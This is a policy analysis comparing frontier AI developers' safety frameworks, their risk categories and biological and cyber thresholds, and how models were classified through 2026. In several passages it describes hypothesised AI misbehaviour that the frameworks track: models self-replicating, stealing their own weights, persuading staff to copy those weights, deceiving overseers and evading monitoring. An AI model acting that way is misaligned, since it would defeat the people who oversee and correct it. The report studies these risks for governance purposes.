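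One of the remaining tasks was a small piece of AI development, in which the model had to retrain an open-source language model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday but otherwise behave normally. However, Anthropic did not treat automated AI research as a danger at ASL-3. It appeared only in an early guess at ASL-4, which described a model whose weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI development programme. Anthropic warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably differ greatly from the final version.

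OpenAI put self-replication and automated AI research under one category, model autonomy. A model would be rated high if it could carry out new, open-ended machine learning tasks that were a significant step towards improving itself. It would be rated critical if it could survive and replicate with little human instruction, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI rated even partial automation of AI research high because it feared that full automation could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next.

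Google DeepMind tracked autonomy and machine learning R&D separately. Its autonomy threshold covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. It set two thresholds for machine learning R&D, one for a model that could greatly speed up research at a leading AI company, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and another for a model that could automate the whole process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

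The policies used the same names for different threat models. Anthropic worried about a model that replicates without anyone directing it to cause harm. Google DeepMind defined autonomy as a misuse risk, in which bad actors exploit a model that can act for long periods and is difficult to contain. It also described the danger of automated AI research largely as the spread of powerful systems to malicious actors, but named "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against humans, as a possible addition. Google DeepMind (2024) confirmed in a later summary of its safety work that its frontier safety team had focused mainly on misuse so far, although it was also working on misalignment.

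### Persuasion

OpenAI rated persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes work, such as talking one-to-one with voters or producing a polished podcast, but a model could produce material of the same quality at almost no cost. A model would be rated medium if it was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, high if it matched someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

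OpenAI's persuasion category also included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). In one sample test, the model would try to persuade OpenAI employees to copy its weights to a new location. The category was therefore partly about models escaping control, as well as about elections and propaganda.

OpenAI reported that when it invited the public to suggest catastrophic misuses of AI, about 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion. Outsiders may have shared the company's concern, or they may have followed its lead, because the announcement of the contest also listed individualised persuasion first among OpenAI's four categories.

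### Whom the companies credited

Anthropic wrote its policy in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing. The policy also mentioned emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice and had developed its replication tests with the group's help. Its acknowledgment of that help is the clearest case in the three documents of a company crediting an outside source for the content of a risk category.

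OpenAI praised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and linked to ARC Evals' proposal, but did not name Anthropic. In its summit update, OpenAI had explained that it chose a different name because a model's abilities can jump without a large increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. The difference was mostly in wording, because Anthropic had already defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explicitly credits METR with first introducing the proposal that OpenAI drew on.

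Google DeepMind cited all its main predecessors in one footnote: a UK government paper on frontier AI safety, METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework. It also thanked METR for its expertise. All three companies planned to retest models after a set increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with gains from better methods. The increase was fourfold for Anthropic, twofold for OpenAI and sixfold for Google DeepMind. The common measure suggests a shared template, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind credited others only for the general approach, so their acknowledgements don't show where they got their categories.

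### How much of today's list existed by May 2024

By May 2024, company policies included the three categories that are now most common: biological weapons, cyber attack and automated AI research. Anthropic was the first to include biological weapons and cyber attack, and OpenAI wrote the first specific thresholds for both. Automated AI research became a separate category in stages. Anthropic mentioned it in a guess about ASL-4, OpenAI set thresholds for it within model autonomy, and Google DeepMind then made it a separate domain. Anthropic was also the first to include autonomous replication, and OpenAI was the first to include persuasion.

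In August 2024, METR described biological weapons, cyber attack, autonomous replication and automated AI research as threat models the three policies shared. But for cyber attack and automated AI research, it quoted only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, probably because Anthropic had not yet set a specific threshold for either.

All three policies already included parts of loss of control, but none made it a separate category. Anthropic's second source of risk included models that act against their designers' intentions, and Google DeepMind was considering adding misaligned AI. OpenAI required dependable evidence that a model with critical abilities would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. OpenAI's governance framework now covers loss of control by name.

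## How far did the categories spread after the Seoul commitments?

Three companies had published a safety framework when the AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024. By March 2025, twelve had, and most of the nine additional companies listed biological weapons and cyberattacks. The commitments they signed do not name any dangers, so the companies chose these themselves.

### What the companies promised

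AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains eight numbered promises. The companies would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in France. They would assess risks before deploying a model and, where appropriate, before and during its training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose such a risk. They would describe the safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. The other promises covered investment in better methods, internal accountability, transparency, and the role of outsiders.

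None of this specifies which risks a company should include. A separate list of good practices mentions testing for "severe and novel threats" and research on "societal risks", but is no more specific than that. The list mentions cybersecurity only as protection for the company's own unreleased model weights. A signatory could have written a framework about election interference or financial crashes and kept its promise, as long as it set thresholds and explained them.

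The commitments gave governments some influence over the thresholds. Companies were to define them with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and to align them with international agreements those governments had joined. Those agreements may have encouraged companies to track chemical and biological weapons, which long-standing treaties ban, but could hardly have led them to track automated AI research, which no treaty covers.

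### What the ministers named

On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on a more specific statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised risks from models that evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating themselves without explicit human approval. "Manipulation" here meant misleading the people who oversee the model, not spreading propaganda to voters.

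The ministers did not name cyber attack, nuclear weapons or automated AI research, although the Bletchley signatories had singled out cybersecurity six months earlier. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the 27 countries. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define dangerous capabilities and thresholds, and hoped to have proposals to consider before the French summit.

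Only one of the nine later lists resembles the ministers' categories, which paired chemical and biological weapons with loss of control and left out cyber attack. That list is from Naver, a company in the summit's host country, and it names loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as its example of misuse. The companies that added cyber attack must have had a reason other than the ministers' statement, such as their own analysis or the frameworks already published.

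### Who signed and who published

The UK government announced the first sixteen signatories as a group spanning the US, China and the Middle East. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit. The table combines both groups with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what each signatory has published.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
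|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Published a related document | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. Nine of the twelve companies that published such a framework are American. The others are Naver, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, nor had Mistral, the only French signatory.

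The deadline seems to have determined when companies published. Six of the nine later frameworks appeared in February 2025, the month of the French summit, though xAI's was a draft. Google DeepMind issued its second version on 4 February. METR (2025) compared frameworks from twelve developers in March 2025. Its December comparison covered the same twelve, so no new developer joined the group in between.

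The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish one. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, also found no published framework from Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, neither of which signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had signed domestic commitments in December 2024 that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), closely resemble the Seoul commitments and include testing for severe threats. Some Chinese developers have therefore made similar promises without publishing a framework that would show which dangers they track.

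The twelve lists are limited evidence of agreement across the industry because they come only from companies that were willing to publish a policy on catastrophic risk. A developer that thought the risk exaggerated would probably not have written one. The institute describes Mistral's leaders as consistently playing down frontier risk. If they had listed the dangers they took seriously, agreement might look weaker.

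Besides publishing a framework, the Seoul text calls in some form for capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. In METR's December 2025 comparison, only six frameworks have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These six companies are half of those with frameworks and less than a third of the twenty signatories. The frameworks also varied in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calculated that a developer combining its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

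### The twelve lists

The next table lists the categories that METR recorded in December 2025, with the date of each company's first version. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, METR used the versions in force at the time, which differ from the originals.

| Developer | First version | Categories in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations |
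| OpenAI | December 2023 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment |
| Naver | June 2024 | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Magic | July 2024 | Cyber attack; AI research; autonomous replication; potentially biological weapons |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
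| G42 | February 2025 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon | February 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
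| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | Cyber attack; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |

METR did not total these categories, so the groupings and counts here are this report's own. Biological weapons, alone or as part of a wider weapons category, appear in eleven of the twelve frameworks, all except Cohere's. Cyber attack appears in ten, or eleven if Cohere's malware entry is included. Automated AI research appears in six. Persuasion appears in two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's. Unlawful discrimination also appears in two, though few people would consider it a standard frontier risk.

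Whether Cohere's malware category should count depends on its purpose. Malware is a tool of cyber attack, but Cohere lists it beside child sexual exploitation and insecure code, which suggests the company is concerned about everyday misuse and faulty products rather than catastrophe. METR also notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields, rather than focusing only on catastrophic ones.

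A stricter count would include a danger only if the developer had set a threshold for it. This would remove Naver and NVIDIA from every row, because METR found no capability thresholds in their frameworks. Anthropic and xAI would drop out for cyber attack only, because Anthropic had listed it as a capability that needed more investigation and xAI relied on its general policy of refusing harmful requests. A more generous count would add Cohere for malware, and Meta for mentioning that automated AI research could enhance a model's other capabilities.

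| Category | Generous count | Main count | Only with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or wider CBRN | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Cyber attack | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Automated AI research | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Persuasion | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If we count only companies that have set a threshold, cyber attack is barely ahead of automated AI research. Three of the ten companies that list cyber attack have no threshold for it, while every company that lists automated AI research has set one. Those three may have adopted a familiar category before deciding what it meant. They may also have found the threshold hard to set, since attacking and defending computer systems take the same skills.

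### Measuring the overlap

A simple way to compare two lists is to divide the number of categories they share by the number that appear in either. The result, called the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

OpenAI and Amazon both cover biological weapons, cyber attack and automated AI research, so they score 3/3, or 1. Google DeepMind covers five categories, including both of Meta's, so those two companies score 2/5, or 0.4. Naver and Meta each cover two categories but share only biological weapons. Naver's other category is loss of control and Meta's is cyber attack, so they score 1/3.

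These scores depend on how finely one divides the categories. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons but places nuclear and radiological threats among its research categories. Amazon covers all four. Counting each kind of weapon separately gives OpenAI four categories and Amazon six, and the pair's score falls from 1 to 4/6, or 0.67.

The mean score across the 66 possible pairs of the twelve frameworks is 0.48, so two developers share, on average, just under half of the categories on their combined lists. In these scores, Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" counts as automated AI research, Google DeepMind's "misalignment" as loss of control, Magic's autonomous replication as a category of its own, and Cohere's examples as four separate categories. Without Cohere, the mean rises to 0.57.

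Some developers' lists match exactly, which the average does not show. Under this grouping, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all have the same three categories, and Meta and G42 have the same two. The remaining six each have a different list. Biological weapons and cyber attack are the common core, to which individual developers add automated AI research, loss of control, persuasion or discrimination.

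The three oldest frameworks overlapped about as much in December 2025 as in their first versions. At first, Anthropic and OpenAI shared three of five categories, Anthropic and Google DeepMind three of four, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind four of five, an average overlap of 0.72. By December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had identical lists, but each shared only three of five categories with Google DeepMind, so the average was 0.73.

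Anthropic and OpenAI had grown more alike, but Google DeepMind had diverged from both by adding manipulation and misalignment, so the three pioneers were no more alike overall than when they started. Most of the apparent convergence came from newcomers adopting the common core.

### The industry's claim of consensus

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported an emerging consensus on CBRN, cyber threats and autonomous behaviour, but it claimed only that each member covered at least two of the three. It could not claim all three because METR's table shows that Meta covered only CBRN and cyber, while the other five members covered every domain, at least by name.

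Developers outside the Forum agreed less on which domains to cover. Of the six with frameworks, only Magic and xAI covered all three domains. Naver, G42 and NVIDIA covered two, and Cohere covered one at most. The Forum's members include the three companies that wrote the first frameworks, so its survey was likely to show more agreement than a survey of the whole industry would.

The breadth of the third domain also makes the frameworks look more alike. The Forum's category of autonomous behaviour includes systems that pursue aims in conflict with human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. These are different dangers, since a model could be obedient and still speed up AI research, or disobedient and useless at it. If automated AI research, loss of control and autonomous replication count as one category, it appears in eight of the twelve frameworks. The average score across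 the 66 pairs then rises from 0.48 to 0.59, even though the companies' policies are the same in both calculations.

The Forum suggested that agreement might form around these risks because governments generally acknowledge them and international laws and norms already cover some of them, whereas cultural differences affect how people see many other AI risks. This reasoning is persuasive for chemical and biological weapons but much less so for autonomous behaviour, which the Forum called "entirely novel" and lacking established methods of assessment, so agreement on that domain needs some other explanation.

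### Revisions in 2026

At least four developers revised their frameworks in the first half of 2026. The Future of Life Institute also counts OpenAI and xAI among the companies that published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached.

| Developer | Latest revisions | Categories or notable changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.0 in February 2026, with four smaller revisions since | Weaker commitments to pause |
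| Microsoft | February 2026 | Still organised around tracked high-risk capabilities |
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control (new) |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D and misalignment |
| OpenAI | Updated by June 2026 | Future of Life Institute still calls for measurable thresholds |
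| xAI | Updated by June 2026 | Future of Life Institute found no test data on automated AI research |

The December 2025 table is still the basis for comparing Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promised frequent reviews of its tracked capabilities, and it issued the new edition a year after the first.

Meta made the clearest change to its list. It renamed its policy the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and published it alongside Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) covered on 8 April. Meta said the policy's new section on loss of control broadened the risks it evaluates. The framework also identifies outcomes that need further research before Meta can measure them rigorously, similar to OpenAI's research categories.

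In July, Meta (2026) used the new category when it assessed an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1, in all three areas. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, had reached the "high" risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons or for cyber attack. It rated loss of control as "moderate or lower". Meta released the model after concluding that, with safeguards, the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" in every area.

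Meta's revision brought its list closer to some developers' lists and further from others. Its score rose from 2/3 to 1 with xAI and from 1/3 to 2/3 with Naver, but fell from 2/3 to 1/2 with Amazon, which tracks automated AI research rather than loss of control. If every other list stayed as it was in December 2025, the average across all 66 pairs would fall from 0.48 to 0.47. If the lists were compared using the Forum's broad autonomy category, the same revision would raise the average from 0.59 to 0.62. Whether Meta joined a consensus therefore depends on whether loss of control and automated AI research are the same kind of danger.

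Google DeepMind created a similar problem when it rearranged its list. Version 3.0 had separate sets of thresholds for machine learning R&D and misalignment, and METR counted five categories. Version 3.1 groups the two together, and the company refers to its "four identified domains". With five categories, Google DeepMind and Meta now score 3/5. With four, they score 3/4 if the combined domain matches Meta's loss of control, and 2/5 if it does not. Rearranging headings can therefore make two companies' lists look more or less alike even when the dangers they assess have not changed.

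Google DeepMind also introduced "tracked capability levels", which apply to significant risks below its existing critical thresholds. It set them for CBRN and for machine learning R&D and misalignment, but not yet for cyber attack or manipulation. A company can thus add detail within a category without changing its list of categories.

Developers also changed what they would do about these dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a dangerous level, in some cases making a pause depend on competitors. The wording of two frameworks supports this. Meta wrote in the first version of its framework that it would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated. Version 2 omits those words from the corresponding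 sentence, which refers only to a table of measures. Google DeepMind can now judge that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. In Seoul, the same companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, whatever their competitors did.

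## Do the shared biological and cyber categories mean the same thing?

Counting shared categories can overstate agreement, because two developers can both list biological weapons but define the danger differently. In practice, most developers share the same biological concern, that someone without specialist training could make a weapon with a model's help. Their definitions of cyber attack have much less in common, and Anthropic, which never set a cyber threshold, no longer lists the category in its policy.

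### Who gets the help

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared its six members' biological thresholds and found that they were slight variations on the same threshold. All six were concerned about a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. This agreement was more specific than the agreement on category names that the Forum reported a month later.

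The Forum claimed full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift to low-skilled people. Several members also had thresholds for experts, but these varied more. The Forum warned that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommended using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

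The table compares six developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft come from their 2025 editions.

| Developer | Whose ability the model raises | Known or novel agents | Baseline | How the developer judges a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; well-funded teams | Known at the lower threshold, novel at the higher | For novel agents, the best AI models of 2023 | Its own analysis, published in regular risk reports |
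| OpenAI | Novices; experts | Known at High, novel at Critical | Tools of 2021 | Automated tests, then the judgement of an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | No distinction | A world without generative AI | Added expected harm in reference scenarios |
| Meta | Small low- or moderate-skill groups; high-skill groups | Both | Public research and tools | Whether the model uniquely enables a threat scenario |
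| Microsoft | Low-skilled people, people with a STEM education, PhD-level experts | Both | Public information, for the lowest level | Four qualitative levels |
| Amazon | Non-experts | No distinction | Public research and tools | Evaluations that demonstrate a crossing |

xAI is difficult to place in these columns. It covers CBRN weapons, but METR notes that it relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. A benchmark score shows which questions a model can answer. To compare that score with the other thresholds, someone would have to decide how high it must be before a student could make a pathogen.

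The policies even differ on who counts as a novice. G42 describes someone with only introductory biology experience, Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and Amazon includes anyone who is not an expert in the subject. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on resources instead of skill, so a trained biologist with little money could fall within it.

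The same rating can also mean different things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help with a known threat. Microsoft used "High" for a model that gives meaningful help to someone with a STEM education and "Critical" for one that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

Microsoft also had a "Medium" level for models that give a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat. OpenAI had one too, and rated two 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as medium because they could help experts plan to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI dropped the level in April 2025, explaining that the level had played no part in how the company applied its policy.

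The thresholds for novel weapons are further apart. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that lets an expert create something comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, can make a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the higher threshold at a model that can replace the few hundred specialists whose scarce expertise is now the main barrier. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A year earlier, the higher threshold covered models that could help "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic revised the newer threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat more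 closely.

### How developers decide that a model has crossed

OpenAI and Anthropic measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The baseline for Anthropic's higher threshold includes access to the best AI models of 2023, while its lower threshold no longer states a baseline. In 2025, Anthropic had compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed that the attacker had funding and up to a year.

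Developers also differ in how they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its decision. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as the indicator for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

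The burden of proof matters most when test results are inconclusive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and otherwise to treat the model as having crossed it. Amazon promised to apply safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold. An unclear result would therefore have triggered stronger safeguards under Anthropic's rule but not necessarily under Amazon's.

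Unclear results are common. When Anthropic announced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

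The Forum suggested testing the stages at which would-be attackers now get stuck, including generating ideas, acquiring materials, designing the weapon and releasing it. It also recommended checking whether a model can do biological research by itself. It did not know which combination of results would show that a model had crossed the threshold, or how much help counts as "significant".

### Why some developers leave out nuclear and radiological weapons

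Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, xAI and NVIDIA list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta lists only chemical and biological weapons, and G42 and Magic list only biological ones. Google DeepMind has broadened its list since 2024, when it covered only biology. OpenAI and Anthropic have narrowed theirs.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories in April 2025 and gave two main reasons. First, basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Second, a builder needs fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, all of which are difficult to get. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about these weapons and planned to consult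 US national security officials.

The physical barriers are a good reason to think that a chatbot adds little to the risk of a nuclear bomb, because it cannot supply enriched uranium. Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving nuclear risk out, because it explains why OpenAI cannot measure the risk but does not show that the risk is small.

Both reasons are weaker for radiological weapons, which can spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so need no fissile material or secret bomb design. OpenAI called them "related but distinct" and gave priority to nuclear weapons because it expected those to be much more severe. It did not argue separately for removing radiological weapons from the tracked list.

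OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, lists all four kinds of weapon, but its two upper risk tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's headings match Amazon's in one document and Meta's in the other, although its thresholds are nearly the same in both.

Both weapons thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the current version (3.4, in effect since July 2026), they cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's notes on the smaller revisions do not mention this change, so it most likely came with the full rewrite in February. Neither the policy nor the February announcement explains it.

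The current policy could still cover nuclear weapons indirectly. Anthropic has a threshold for models that automate research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, and it gives weapons development as an example, but the company currently tests only for automated AI research.

### Thresholds for cyber attack

Biological thresholds mostly describe the person a model helps, while cyber thresholds depend more on how much of an attack the model can carry out itself and how well defended the target is.

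Google DeepMind's original 2024 framework had one cyber threshold for helping an amateur and another for automating attacks on poorly defended organisations. OpenAI's "High" threshold is harder to reach. A model must remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

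To reach the "Critical" level, a model must still either, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

The distinction between known and unknown security flaws resembles the one between known and novel biological agents, but it is less useful for ranking danger. An attacker can do great damage with a known flaw that victims have not fixed. OpenAI's "High" level therefore includes models that increase the volume of familiar attacks.

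OpenAI's cyber thresholds also lack the fixed baseline of its biological one. They refer to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a year, which leaves them open to risk creep.

Among the other developers, Meta and Microsoft each used the same general method for cyber attack as they did for weapons. In its first framework, Meta based its assessment on whether a model uniquely enabled a threat scenario, while Microsoft rated the capability from low to critical. G42 defined the danger as a model that "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". Taken literally, that would include almost any capable coding model. xAI had no specific cyber threshold.

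OpenAI's required safeguards also show that it treats cyber attack as something a model might do on its own, as well as a form of misuse. At "High" in both biology and cyber, OpenAI requires protection against malicious users and theft. For cyber, it also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasoned that a model skilled at hacking and able to act for long periods without direction could evade monitoring.

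### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic has treated cyber attack as an unresolved question since at least 2024. Its new policy that year listed cyber operations only as a capability that required "significant investigation", according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept that arrangement. Anthropic defined the danger as a significant ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but did not know where to set the threshold or which safeguards to require. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary by the time models had this ability, partly because defenders could use it too. Anthropic promised to consult experts, to test its models before or after release, and to consider giving different users different levels of access.

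It took the opposite view of CBRN weapons in the same document, seeing "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". This is a sensible reason to treat the two dangers differently. Software companies can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a vaccine usually takes much longer to develop and distribute. However, the defensive benefit in cyber depends on how quickly people install fixes, and many organisations are slow to do so.

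Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Cyber operations are not among the thresholds or on a list for further study. Anthropic has not explained the removal in the policy or in its February announcement. Based on the policy alone, Anthropic is no longer one of the developers that list cyber attack, although it was when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025.

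Outside this policy, Anthropic still restricts cyber use. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. Security professionals can apply for one of three access tiers, which have fewer blocks and more advanced capabilities. This resembles the tiered access that Anthropic said in 2025 it would consider. Anthropic adopted this safeguard without defining the capability level that would require it.

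### Two hypothetical models under three frameworks

Suppose a model helps an undergraduate science student produce a known, deadly pathogen. It helps much more than textbooks and search engines would, but rival models on the market already provide most of that help.

OpenAI would rate the model "High", because the student has a basic technical background, the agent is known and the rival models did not exist in 2021. Anthropic would find that the model had crossed its lower weapons threshold if the student could also deploy the pathogen and the pathogen had serious potential for catastrophe.

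Applying Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold would require estimating harm. If the model raises the student's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and success would kill 1,000 people, each attempt adds 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths. Whether that amounts to harm "at severe scale" depends on how many people are likely to try. The rival models would not affect the result, because Google DeepMind compares the model with a world that has no generative AI. They could affect Amazon's result, because Amazon measures uplift beyond publicly available tools.

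Suppose another model can find unknown software flaws, but only when an expert tells it where to look and corrects its mistakes. It would not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, because it needs human help. Whether it meets the "High" threshold is debatable. It has not automated the discovery of flaws, but if each expert can now search ten times as much software, it may have removed a bottleneck.

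The second model would fall below both of Google DeepMind's 2024 thresholds, since it neither helps an amateur nor attacks anything by itself. Anthropic would have investigated it further under its 2025 policy if the help was significant, but its current policy has no threshold for it. The first model would therefore probably require stronger safeguards at all three companies, while the second might require them only at OpenAI.

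### How developers classified real models

In 2025 the most important decisions concerned biology. OpenAI found that without safeguards, its deep research system was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully with known biological threats. In April it still believed that none of its models could pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. In May, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop attackers with modest resources from making chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

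OpenAI adopted a similar approach to biology later that year, and has since confirmed that it treats some models as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule out that they have. Meta's July 2026 assessment of Muse Spark 1.1 took the same approach to both biology and cyber. Many of these classifications therefore mean that a company could not show its model was safe enough without stronger safeguards. They are weaker evidence that the model could help someone build a weapon.

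Cyber ratings rose quickly in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reported that chief executive Sam Altman expected an update to OpenAI's coding model to receive the company's first "High" cyber rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity at launch, again as a precaution.

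The question next came up with GPT-6 Astra. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra but had not yet classified it. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level (*Path to Astra*, September 2026), and two days later it began a limited release.

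This was the first real test of OpenAI's strictest rule. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but left those safeguards undefined. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and was holding back its largest planned run.

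The 2025 framework allows the release of a "Critical" model once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, so releasing Astra did not by itself break the rules. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that OpenAI would give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. But the framework set no standard for safeguards at this level, so outsiders could not use it to judge whether these limits were strict enough.

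On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, to selected customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated only "High". OpenAI reported that its researchers had used the new model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity. The model had also helped write working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

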